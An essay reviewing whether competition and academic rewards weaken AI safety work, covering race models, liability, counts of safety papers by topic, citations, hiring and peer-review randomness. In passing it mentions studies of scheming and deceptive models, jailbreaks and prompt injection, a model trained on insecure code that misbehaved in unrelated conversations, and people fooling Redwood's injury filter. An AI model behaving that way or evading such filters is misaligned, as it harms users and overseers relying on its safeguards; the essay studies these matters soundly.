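All these results assume that a company must give up some speed to be safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety takes one unit off a team's score. If it took off only half a unit, the leader in the example with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 could choose complete safety without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to zero.

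The assumption fits some safety work well. Chips that run safety tests cannot train a new model at the same time, and a two-week test can delay a release by two weeks. It fits other work badly, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which also made AI models easier to sell and so gave companies a commercial reason to use it. The models of competition may therefore describe the last weeks of testing before a release better than safety research in general.

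Even where safety work slows companies down, making them do more of it may achieve less than it seems. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every company uses for safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The chance would fall further if the companies did not respond to the lower danger by putting more into capability as well.

The models also assume that the companies agree on how large the danger is. A company that thinks its AI is harmless will test it too little even without competitors, and slowing the race would not change its mind. Small differences in how danger grows can also change the results. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that each further step adds less danger as the technology gets further ahead of existing safety measures. Its two evenly matched firms pause when the technology is only slightly beyond what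 those measures can handle, but race when it is far beyond. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the added danger never shrinks, and their firms race early and stop later.

### Customers and liability

Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful. Customers will stop using a coding assistant that deletes their files, and a business that handles medical records may pay more for an AI model that keeps them private. The companies in Gan's model gain nothing from serving customers during the race, so it leaves this incentive out.

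Customers are a better check on some dangers than on others. They notice when a product fails them, but not whether it would help a stranger break into a hospital's network, and some prefer a model that refuses fewer requests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that competition did not stop social media companies from spreading addictive content, even though that content harmed their own users.

Liability could fill part of this gap by making companies pay for harm to others. Choi and colleagues model two companies that can release an AI product now or test it further first. An unsafe product harms society, and its maker pays for part of the harm. They calculate that a company without rivals should pay for the same share of the harm as it keeps of the gain from a safe product. If a safe product would bring the company $10 million in profit and its customers $20 million in benefits, that share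 is a third. If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would hold back some products that were worth the risk.

When two companies compete, even the right level of liability may not stop them from releasing too early. Together they might earn more by testing for longer, but each can take customers from the other by releasing first, so both release early. This is more likely when their technologies are similar, because a company whose product turns out to be safe can then expect its rival's to be safe too, and will regret having let the rival go first.

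Competition can also make companies too cautious. When testing reveals little and the companies' technologies are similar, each company wants to see whether the other's product causes harm before releasing its own. Sometimes neither releases, although they would earn more in total if both did. Choi and colleagues conclude that liability works best if governments also reduce the advantage of releasing first, though governments may have few tools for doing this.

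Liability has limits, because a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that destroys it, and nobody can sue after one that kills everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that well-designed liability would still help. A company about to release a system cannot tell in advance whether a failure would be small or enormous, since both could come from the same fault in the system's goals. Fear of paying for smaller failures would therefore make it more careful about larger ones. Liability would not help with a fault that causes no trouble in ordinary use and appears only once a system is powerful enough to do enormous harm.

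## Do rewards steer AI researchers away from safety problems?

Most AI researchers surveyed in 2019 thought safety deserved more priority, yet only 0.3% of the papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted that year were about it. The survey used a broader definition of safety than the paper count, but the contrast is still sharp enough to suggest that something kept researchers away from a subject they thought important.

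Since then the share has grown about 25-fold, to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 count covers only ICLR and ICML. Of the 55,794 papers that the three conferences accepted from 2019 onwards, 2,328 (4.2%) were about safety. Conference rewards have not prevented this growth, though they may have slowed it.

### How to count a safety paper

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used the title and abstract of each of the 55,794 papers to assign it to one of four classes: AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities.

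Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used later DeepSeek models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences into almost the same four classes. They wanted to know whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and found that no safety paper named Black communities in its abstract. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of papers) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. The share grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, when the number of safety papers went from 160 to 580.

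The two counts show the same trend, but they are not independent. Both include ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, both rely on models from the same company, and both use a narrow definition of safety: work on problems such as misuse and loss of control of highly capable systems. For example, a paper on making an ordinary image classifier more robust goes into the reliability class.

A broader definition of safety gives a very different set of papers. An earlier classification by Roytburg and Miller counted robustness and similar topics as safety. Silva and Oduro labeled only 27% of its 1,882 safety papers as safety, and nearly all the rest as reliability or general machine learning.

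Because models also make mistakes, Silva and Oduro had a second model, from a different developer, classify samples of the same papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper concerned safety or ethics at all, but only 85% on whether that concern was central enough for the paper to count.

Because most papers are not about safety, even a small error rate could inflate the count of safety papers. If the model wrongly labelled 1% of the other papers as safety, it would add about 670 false cases to a total of 2,182. In 2020, however, it labelled only 34 of 6,946 papers as safety, so its false-positive rate that year cannot have been above 0.5%. Random mistakes at that rate could not produce the 6.4% of papers labelled as safety in 2025. A change in vocabulary could explain more of the rise, because the model classifies papers from their abstracts alone and may label the same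 kind of work differently once researchers start to describe it as safety.

### What safety researchers publish

Most of the growth has been in a few topics.

| Topic | What researchers do | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as intended | 457 | 398 |
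| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find its failures | 286 | 422 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise work that people struggle to check | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether a model could help cause serious harm | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | Study models that hide their aims | 34 | 14 |
| Control | Limit the damage a disobedient model can do | 9 | 2 |
| Model organisms | Give a model a fault on purpose, to study it | 5 | 3 |
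| All safety papers, including other topics | | 2,328 | 2,182 |

Almost half of the papers from the three conferences are about interpretability or alignment training. About 2% are about dangerous-capability evaluations, although AI companies base important release decisions on these evaluations. Silva and Oduro found even fewer such papers, perhaps partly because they left out the conferences' separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models).

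Safety researchers also favour automated metrics, which are scores that a computer can calculate, such as how often a model refuses a harmful request. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers relied on these metrics, while about 1% included a study of people and 0.8% used evidence from systems already in use. Among ethics papers, 69% relied on automated metrics, about 10% studied people and 5% drew on systems in use.

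Rewards could explain this pattern, because a researcher can run an automated test many times before a deadline, while a study of how people use a product may take a year. But the comparison with ethics exaggerates how much rewards matter. A third of the ethics papers and 3% of the safety papers came from specialist ethics conferences, where reviewers may value other kinds of evidence. Researchers in the two fields also study different questions. They can learn how a model stores a fact by looking at the model alone, but to find out whether it discriminates against job applicants, they have to look at applicants.

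Some work is also hard to do outside a company. University researchers can download a model with open weights and study its internals, but they cannot see a commercial chatbot's records without its owner's permission. Testing thoroughly whether a model helps people make weapons requires rare expertise, and researchers may have good reason not to publish the details.

Both counts omit workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears, so the five papers on model organisms are a poor guide to how many people study them. If a count that included preprints and blogs showed that such work is common there, the low conference figure would reflect where researchers publish rather than what they choose to study.

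### Citations

The available figures suggest that safety papers bring researchers more credit than other AI work, so the pursuit of credit probably doesn't steer them away from safety. *The state of global AI safety research*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research, estimated that safety made up about 2% of AI articles from 2017 to 2022. Safety articles averaged 33 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. A later update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, estimated that safety's share was still about 2% for 2018 to 2023, with an average of 28 citations for safety articles and 16 for AI articles in general.

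ETO's 2% and the 8.3% at the conferences measure different things. ETO defines safety much more broadly, including work on fairness and on explaining models, but its 2% is a share of all AI research with an English title and abstract, most of which never reaches a leading conference.

The field's growth may also explain part of the citation advantage. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers one year and 400 the next, and each new paper cites ten from the year before. The first year's papers then receive an average of 40 citations each, compared with ten in a field that stays the same size. ETO found that the yearly number of safety articles roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023. If AI research as a whole grew more slowly, safety articles would have gained citations even if readers valued them no more than other articles. A few famous papers can also raise the average without helping the typical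 author.

Credit also varies within safety research. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) found that papers introducing safety benchmarks for language models receive fewer citations on average than other papers on language model safety, which average about 48. Benchmark papers did better on some citation measures in two areas, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to do what it normally refuses) and prompt injection (attacks that hide instructions in material a model reads). A researcher who wanted only citations would not avoid safety research, but might avoid building benchmarks for its less popular problems.

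### What companies and universities publish

Companies have stronger commercial reasons than universities to favour work on capabilities, yet they publish proportionally more on safety. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They gave each institution credit for its share of a paper's authors. Safety and reliability accounted for 16% of the company papers and 12% of the university papers.

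The mix of topics fits a commercial motive better than the total number of papers does. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers covered what Strauss and colleagues considered high-risk uses and problems of AI products, such as medical advice, misinformation and persuasion. Companies have the best data on these problems, but publishing it could hurt sales or help someone sue. Strauss and colleagues also blame a belief among many safety researchers that the greatest danger comes from powerful future models. Their figures cannot show how much each influence matters. They found the papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so they will have missed some.

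Company papers on generative AI received 78 citations on average, compared with 22 for university papers. These averages cover all topics, not just safety, and individual papers can change them a lot. The data left out an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, whose citations, about 13,000, would have raised OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters. The difference between companies and universities is less clear in ETO's figures for safety articles from 2019 to 2024. Microsoft averaged about 100 citations per article, Carnegie Mellon University 90, and IBM 45.

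Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tried to measure how the companies' priorities had changed by having a language model classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. He found that safety's share of publications had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at Google DeepMind and fallen at Anthropic. The decline at Anthropic surprised him because of the company's reputation for safety.

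Readers of Finke's post pointed out two problems. He had missed a separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research, so at least part of the fall may not be real. The more serious problem is that companies rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable. Suppose a company has 100 research projects, ten of them on safety, and publishes eight of the safety projects but only nine of the other 90. Safety then makes up 47% of its publications but only 10% of its research. The 16% that Strauss and colleagues found for companies may overstate safety's share of research for the same reason. Staff numbers and computing budgets would be better evidence of what companies reward, but companies seldom disclose them.

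### Jobs and pay

Conference papers help people get jobs. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) studied 150,000 computer scientists and found that papers at AI conferences predicted moves to leading technology firms more strongly than moves to universities. A student who wants to work at one of these firms therefore has as much reason to care about getting papers accepted as one who wants to become a professor.

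A candidate's connections also matter for university posts. In *Forecasting Faculty Placement from Patterns in Co-authorship Networks*, Dies, Liu and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tried to predict which of 1,974 newly hired American computer scientists had got their first post at one of the ten highest-ranked departments. Predictions that used the co-authorship network were about 10% more accurate than those that used only publication records. Adding the network still improved accuracy by about 7% when the predictions already used both publications and the rank of the candidate's doctoral department. These results cover only people who got a post, so they do not show what keeps others out. But they give students a reason to choose a well-connected supervisor, and perhaps that supervisor's topic, over the problem they think is most important.

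Safety employers sometimes value conference papers, as other AI employers do. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, advertised for a research engineer and listed at least one paper at a top conference as a sign of a good fit. It gave journal articles less weight and also favoured experience in areas relevant to safety. An employer advertising on the NeurIPS website for researchers to work on AI-generated images and videos also preferred candidates with a strong record at leading conferences or journals. For jobs like these, a safety paper at a major conference should help a candidate at least as much as a paper on another subject.

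Many safety organisations seem to rely less on publications. MATS Research, which runs a training programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a colleague's recommendation, more than a list of papers. *Survey results* (2025), from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports the views of 38 people running organisations that work on AI safety. They urged applicants to show their work in public through projects, blog posts and videos. People who want to work for these organisations have less need to choose topics that conference reviewers will like, though students also applying to universities cannot ignore the reviewers.

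Plenty of people want to enter AI safety research. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many research fellowships in the field accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows were due to finish in 2026. The low acceptance rates overstate the competition because some people apply to several programmes. MATS Research found that the main shortage was of senior researchers who could supervise newcomers. If rewards do keep people out of safety research, the loss of experienced researchers with attractive alternatives may matter most.

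Industry pays top AI researchers far more than universities do. In the United States, the earnings of the top 1% of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. Top university salaries rose from $301,000 to $392,000, so the ratio between the two grew from about two to about five. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* found that young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions were the most likely to leave for industry, and that their later work tended to be less novel and less influential.

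The pay gap is between industry and universities, not between capabilities and safety work, and a researcher who leaves a university for an AI company may go there to work on safety. Testing whether money draws people away from safety would require comparing the salaries of similar people doing capabilities and safety work at the same company, and comparing salaries at companies with those at safety non-profits. Publication records cannot settle the question, because researchers who move permanently from universities to industry then publish 65% fewer papers a year, and outsiders cannot see much of what they choose to work on.

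### Quick papers and fashionable topics

The best descriptions of how rewards change a researcher's choices come from a neighbouring field, AI for social impact. For *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 people who use AI to help groups such as homeless people and poor farmers. Their projects succeed only if a charity, hospital or government agency uses the system, and getting to that point can take months of engineering and visits to the people it is meant to help.

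One interviewee said that a doctoral student on such a project might spend months getting a system into use with no clear route to a paper, while other students published three papers a year. Another could not find anywhere to publish field work, so had to "smuggle it in" as an application at the end of a paper about a new method. That meant adding technical improvements of little use to anyone. One of the study's authors admitted including trivial theorems to satisfy reviewers.

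These accounts concern which problems researchers choose as well as how they present their work, because several interviewees thought the rewards led academics to drop useful projects. However, all the interviewees had published in the field, so the interviews cannot show how many people gave up or never started. They also provide little evidence about safety topics that need no field work. An interpretability researcher with a downloaded model can produce papers quickly. The pressure the interviewees describe is more likely to affect studies of deployed systems, which safety papers rarely use as evidence.

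Fashion matters too, though perhaps less than speed. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2026 and found that papers with the same average reviewer score had different chances of acceptance depending on their research area. Among 2026 papers that scored close to 5 out of 10, acceptance rates typically differed by about six percentage points between two topics. In the most extreme comparison, which pooled all six years, the five most favoured topics had an acceptance rate eight times that of the five least favoured.

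In 2026, ICLR accepted 32.5% of papers in ten fast-growing areas, such as agents built on language models, and 24.6% in ten older areas that were shrinking or growing slowly. Typical scores in the two groups were almost the same. The final decision-makers may have had good reasons that the scores did not capture, and Xu and colleagues do not call the difference unfair.

They did not examine AI safety separately, so their results do not show whether reviewers favour it. Reducing hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) was one of the fast-growing topics, and ICLR accepted those papers at about its average rate. If novelty helps papers get accepted, recent safety topics may have benefited, and a safety problem that stays unsolved for ten years could lose that advantage while remaining just as important.

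A rough calculation suggests that a researcher gains more from working quickly than from following fashion. Moving from one of the older areas to one of the new ones would raise the expected number of accepted papers by about a third, if the researcher did equally well in both. Submitting three papers a year instead of one would triple that number. Bergstrom and colleagues' model of how scientists choose problems would predict crowding wherever expected credit per unit of effort is highest, which in AI probably means new topics that are quick to study.

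### Telling rewards apart from other causes

The share of papers on safety rose fastest soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The release gave researchers new systems to study, but it also brought public alarm and more interest from funders and employers. The timing therefore fits several explanations, and telling them apart requires comparing different topics and different people.

New capabilities should have helped some kinds of safety research much more than others. Red-teaming a chatbot requires access to one, whereas agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason, can be done on paper. In Silva and Oduro's data, agent foundations fell from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, though the number of papers rose from six to about eight because the total grew so much. If general enthusiasm for safety had driven that growth, theory should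 have grown much more. This suggests that having models to experiment on mattered a great deal, unless conference reviewers dislike that kind of theory. Comparing submissions with acceptances would show whether reviewers were rejecting it or researchers were submitting little of it.

Research on AI ethics stayed at roughly 5% to 7% of accepted papers while safety research grew. Public interest should have helped ethics as well, because newspapers and politicians worry about discrimination and privacy. Either the public concern that influenced researchers was specifically about powerful AI, or something else mattered more.

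Specialist funding probably explains only part of the growth. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. By 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with available full text had such a link. Over the whole period, 120 papers acknowledged Open Philanthropy, the largest specialist funder. These counts miss some links and would not include grants from general science agencies. Some researchers may also have trained on early grants and later worked without them. A better test would compare how much safety research applicants did in the five years after they narrowly won or narrowly missed a safety grant.

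The same approach could isolate the effect of credit. Miserocchi and colleagues already use a leading AI conference's acceptance decisions to study researchers' careers. Researchers could use such decisions to compare authors whose first safety paper was narrowly accepted with those whose paper was narrowly rejected, and see how many in each group kept working on safety. If the accepted authors stayed at a much higher rate, credit would be influencing what people study. If both groups stayed at similar rates, conference acceptance would be unlikely to be what keeps researchers in the field, and pay, funding or interest in the problems would become more likely explanations.

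## Is AI safety research done less carefully because of these pressures?

Careless work is harder to detect than a change of topic, because an abstract shows what a paper is about but not which checks were skipped. The best evidence that racing makes scientists careless comes from research on protein structures, so how well it applies to AI safety research depends on how similar that field is to structural biology.

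### From proteins to AI models

Hill and Stein chose structural biology because its discoveries are separate and comparable, and because they could tell how close two projects were to each other, estimate each project's potential before it began, and measure how well scientists had carried it out. In AI safety research, rivalry is fairly easy to measure and quality can be measured in part, but projects are hard to compare and their potential is hard to predict.

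Protein structures all answer the same kind of question, usually by the same method, but safety papers range from the mathematics of small networks to tests of whether people can persuade a chatbot to help with a crime. Researchers could study just one narrow type of paper, such as those that test defences against the same set of jailbreaks, but they would then learn little about the rest of the field.

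Rivalry is easier to detect because preprints are dated, and software can search for papers with similar ideas that appeared within weeks of each other. ICLR also publishes rejected submissions, which would reveal some of the losing teams, but not those that gave up when they learned of a rival.

Hill and Stein could predict only a small part of the variation in citations to protein structures, and citations may be even harder to predict in AI. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the reviewing for NeurIPS in 2014, examined 414 papers accepted that year in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). After seven years, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. If experts who have read the finished papers cannot tell which will matter, nobody is likely to do much better before the work starts.

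AI has no archive that automatically scores the quality of every result. Language models can now find some kinds of error in papers, but they are better at spotting a wrong formula than a missing experiment.

The same behaviour may occur in AI even if nobody can repeat the protein study there. According to Hill and Stein, racing lowers quality only where researchers lose a lot by coming second and where steady work, rather than a lucky breakthrough, makes a project better. Most experimental safety research seems to meet the second condition, since another training run or a fairer comparison nearly always improves it. It is less certain that safety researchers lose a lot by coming second. They also disagree about which problems matter most, so any haste is probably less concentrated on important questions than it is in protein research.

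### Deadlines, preprints and mistakes

Conference deadlines could make AI researchers hurry even when they have no rivals. NeurIPS data from 2014 provide some evidence about deadlines, but for reviewers rather than authors. Cortes and Lawrence found that late reviews were shorter and gave higher scores with less confidence. Hurrying might well explain this, but so might a lack of interest in the paper, which could also have made the reviewer late.

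Preprints offer another way to look for haste. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimated whether posting a preprint before review helps a paper get accepted, using 10,297 submissions to ICLR from 2018 to 2022. They matched 1,486 papers that were posted early with similar papers that were not. Before they adjusted for quality, early posting seemed to raise the chance of acceptance by roughly 10 percentage points. When they adjusted for quality using later citations, the effect fell below four points in seven of nine versions of the analysis, and it was not statistically significant in four of the nine.

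An author therefore gains little in review by rushing out a preprint, although she may still want an early date to claim priority. The early papers also received more than twice as many citations over three years as the papers matched with them. This suggests the work was not hasty, but fame also brings citations, and some authors may have posted early because they finished early. Elazar and colleagues did not measure how carefully the authors worked.

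In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring care. They used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables, in 2,500 published AI papers. The average number of mistakes per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 at NeurIPS, and from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025 at ICLR. Human experts confirmed 83% of a sample of 316 flagged mistakes. In a separate test, GPT-5 found only 60% of the errors the researchers planted, so it probably misses many real ones. Most mistakes were minor, but about 31% of the NeurIPS papers had at least one that might affect how readers understood or used the results.

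Bianchi and colleagues' figures give little support to their suggestion that authors make mistakes because they are racing against deadlines. If deadlines caused most of the mistakes, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal that takes submissions all year, should have clearly fewer. The papers they examined from the journal averaged 5.5 mistakes in 2025, which is more than ICLR's and only slightly fewer than NeurIPS's.

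The comparison is rough because journal papers may be longer, and authors may have written some of them for a conference that rejected them. Length probably doesn't explain the whole rise at NeurIPS, since the rise also appeared when the program read only the first ten pages of each paper. But the sample covers AI research in general, so it doesn't show whether safety papers are better or worse than the rest.

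### What luck does to the reward for care

Careful work helps an author get published only if reviewers notice it and their opinion decides the outcome. NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees to measure how much the outcome depends on who reviews a paper. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second experiment and compares it with the first.

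| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement if both had accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |

Many of these papers were borderline. In 2021 the organisers showed committee members the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two had disagreed. In 48% of the replies, members said the paper could have gone either way, and in only 7% they said the other committee had been right. But sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. The organisers rejected four papers for what they considered a fatal flaw, although one committee had accepted them.

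A simple calculation suggests that so much luck affects careful work in a more complicated way than just discouraging it. Suppose a committee's score is partly quality and partly luck, both following a bell curve. The two committees' average scores in 2021 had a correlation of 0.586, so let quality account for 58.6% of the variation in scores, and let the conference accept the top 22.7% of papers, as the committees did. These assumptions reproduce the finding that a second committee would turn down about half of the accepted papers. Now suppose that extra checks raise a paper's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation.

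| Paper before the extra checks | Chance of acceptance without luck | Chance of acceptance with luck |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0%, still 0% afterwards | 12%, rising to 19% |
| Just below the cutoff | 0%, rising to 100% | 33%, rising to 44% |
| At the edge of the top 7% | 100%, still 100% afterwards | 73%, rising to 82% |

Averaged over all papers, the extra checks raise the chance of acceptance by 6.2 percentage points when luck affects the decision and by 8.2 points when it doesn't, so luck removes about a quarter of the reward. It weakens the incentive most for authors just below the cutoff, but it gives those with average or excellent papers a reason to improve their work that they would not otherwise have. On these figures, luck alone is a weak reason to expect careless research.

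A bigger problem is that reviewers may not notice when a check is missing. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined each criticism in the 2021 reviews and estimated that a single reviewer raises about 6.4% of the issues that a larger group would eventually raise. If a missing check is as easy to spot as the average issue, the chance that at least one of four reviewers mentions it is only 23%, although reviewers presumably notice a glaring omission more often.

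Researchers who do a check may still be criticized for leaving it out. Liu, Guo and colleagues found that the reviewed paper clearly refuted 18% of the concrete criticisms they examined. They had a language model judge this from the final versions of the papers, so some authors may have added the missing material after the review.

Among papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, those with higher review scores tended to be cited more later, which led Cortes and Lawrence to conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. If so, authors have a reason to remove visible faults but less reason to improve their papers further.

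Some evidence suggests that authors put in less effort when they think acceptance is less likely. The organisers of the 2021 experiment asked authors to respond to each committee's reviews independently. For 50 papers, the authors replied only to the committee that had given higher scores, and some told the organisers that they would write a detailed reply only where the scores were better. Replying to reviewers is different from checking an experiment, so this is only indirect evidence about how carefully authors do their research.

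*Will anyone review this paper?* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2025) models how luck in peer review can increase submissions. In the model, authors submit to a leading journal if the expected benefit outweighs the burden of submitting. If publication is worth five times that burden, they submit when their chance of acceptance is above 20%, and if it is worth ten times the burden, they submit when the chance is above 10%. Less accurate reviewing encourages more authors to submit, and the extra papers overload reviewers, who become less accurate still. The model treats each paper's quality as fixed from the start, so it cannot show whether authors would also take less care.

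*Double blind vs. open review* (2020) simulates authors who can choose how hard to work. Low-effort research remained attractive under every peer review system the researchers tried, whereas the benefit of good work to an author's reputation mattered consistently. This suggests that what happens after publication may influence authors' care more than anything reviewers do, although the researchers say their model is not meant to depict peer review realistically.

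Reviewing does not seem to have become much more random as AI conferences have grown. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) uses ICLR's public scores to estimate that two committees would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers between 2017 and 2025. The estimates show no reliable trend, though submissions rose about 24-fold. Huang calls them exploratory, and the method somewhat understated disagreement when checked against the 2021 experiment. If the estimates are roughly right, more random reviewing is unlikely to explain why Bianchi and colleagues found more mistakes each year.

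### Who checks safety papers

Safety claims arguably need more checking than other claims about AI. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that a method which works 99.9% of the time may still fail in the one case that causes a disaster. He examined ten safety papers to see how they handle this: four on training models with human feedback, three on red-teaming and safety evaluation, two on interpretability, and one on robustness.

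None of the ten papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. Nine discussed their limitations in some detail. The only four to report worst-case or adversarial results were the red-teaming and robustness papers, whose subject is such testing. Only one met Navaie's standard for openness about data and methods.

Ten papers is a very small sample. With no cases found, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate runs from zero to 27.8%. Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common. He was the only coder, so it is unclear whether another reader would have classified the papers the same way. He also uses the result to support a code of research practice that he proposes in the same article. He is now working on a larger sample with a second coder.

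The finding on verification has a more basic weakness. Other researchers can seldom replicate a study before it is published, so a paper would count as unverified even if several teams confirmed it a month later. The pilot suggests that safety researchers rarely get outsiders to test a claim before publishing it, but it doesn't show whether anyone tests the claim afterwards. Navaie also coded no papers from other areas of AI, where the figure might be zero too.

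### Wrong or incomplete?

Reports of failed replications are mostly informal. One researcher wrote that a well-received safety paper was mostly false and that its good statistics came from running the evaluation in a very particular way, but did not name the paper, so outsiders cannot check the claim. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, an essay that proposes a team to repeat safety studies, reports that senior researchers have raised similar worries, mostly in private.

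Successful replications can be just as hard to find. In 2025 researchers reported that a model they had trained to write insecure computer code also began to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Another researcher repeated the experiment after removing one kind of training example that might have explained the result, and the bad behaviour still appeared. This confirmation appeared in a comment on social media. If many confirmations are reported this way, safety research may look less reliable than it is.

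The essay's author doubts that many influential papers are plainly wrong, and thinks it is more common for their claims to be true in some sense but incomplete. For example, an effect may appear in only one family of models, or a new method may beat an older one because the researchers set up the older one badly. The author expects most replications to confirm the original, with at most a couple of very minor problems.

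Rerunning the original code would miss many of these problems because it would repeat any mistakes in the code. The proposed team would instead rebuild each experiment from its written description. This takes much longer, and even a minimal replication can cost thousands of dollars in computing time.

Readers of the essay questioned whether safety research needs such a team. One argued that important results attract critics anyway, as happened with a well-known graph from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Another thought AI companies must test a safety method before they adopt it. The author replied that any such tests stay private, and that by the time a result is famous enough to attract critics, other researchers have already built on it.

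One reader asked for a real case where early replication would have helped. The author cited a 2022 project by Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, because its researchers had admitted that parts of their original account were misleading.

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler and colleagues trained a filter to stop a story-writing model from describing injuries. They paid people to find passages that fooled the filter, and trained it further on those passages. The time people needed to fool it then roughly doubled, from 13 to 26 minutes with a software tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

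A few months later, Redwood published a retrospective on the project, which had fallen well short of its aim of building a filter with no failures anyone could find. The filter still let through injuries in randomly chosen text, and the extra training had not made this rarer. Some of the remaining failures were glaring. Redwood thought its own training choices might have been to blame, so it did not conclude that the approach was hopeless. But it added a note to its original announcement saying that the tone had been too positive for such weak results.

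The figures of 26 and 44 minutes were correct, and nothing in the retrospective contradicts them. But a reader who saw only those figures could easily have overestimated how close the method was to protecting a dangerous system. An outside team that tested the filter on random text might have noticed the gap.

However, the case is poor evidence about the effect of rewards. Redwood's researchers may have hoped to impress funders or recruits, or they may have been too optimistic about a project they had worked hard on. They also corrected the impression themselves within months, without a rival forcing them to.

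### Safety tests that measure something else

Researchers can run a safety test carefully and still learn little about safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. They combined dozens of language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, weighting the tests to capture the most variation between models. They measured how closely results on safety benchmarks followed that score.

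Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed models' general capability. One such benchmark was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, so a model can do better by knowing more. Resistance to jailbreaks was less closely related to capability. On a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous. Ren and colleagues used the word "safetywashing" for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

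When scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with capability, a better score is weak evidence that safety research has achieved anything, since a larger model might have improved just as much without it. The benchmark can still be useful, because more capable models may really be safer in some respects. The models in the study are now old, and the correlations may have changed since.

Several of the same researchers later built MASK, a 2025 benchmark that measures honesty separately from accuracy. It uses neutral questions to find out what a model believes, then pressures the model to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, which a test of accuracy alone would not have shown.

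Rewards might encourage benchmarks that track capability, because developers can then announce better results with each new model. Ren and colleagues did not test that explanation. Researchers may also have chosen questions with clear right answers because those are easier to score.

### How to find the cause

Safety research could be weak even without priority races or publication incentives, because the field is young, its methods change quickly, and large experiments are expensive.

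Hill and Stein used structural-genomics groups, which care less about publishing first, to separate the effects of competition from those of difficulty. AI safety has a rough equivalent in organisations that pay little attention to publication lists when they hire. If the need to publish makes people careless, papers from these organisations should contain fewer errors than papers on the same topics by students seeking university jobs. The comparison would be imperfect, because the organisations may have more money or attract more experienced people.

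Hill and Stein's survey experiment would be cheap to repeat with safety researchers. It would show whether they expect to skip checks when they have a rival, but not whether they actually skip them.

A conference could test whether these pressures make safety research less careful by running a randomised experiment. Two months before the deadline, researchers would register their safety projects and list the checks they planned to do. The conference would give a randomly chosen half of them six extra weeks. In a separate draw from all the researchers, it would promise half that reviewers would ignore any similar work published after they registered, and it would print their registration date on their papers. Later, assessors who did not know who had received the extra time or the promise would count the serious errors and note which planned checks were missing.

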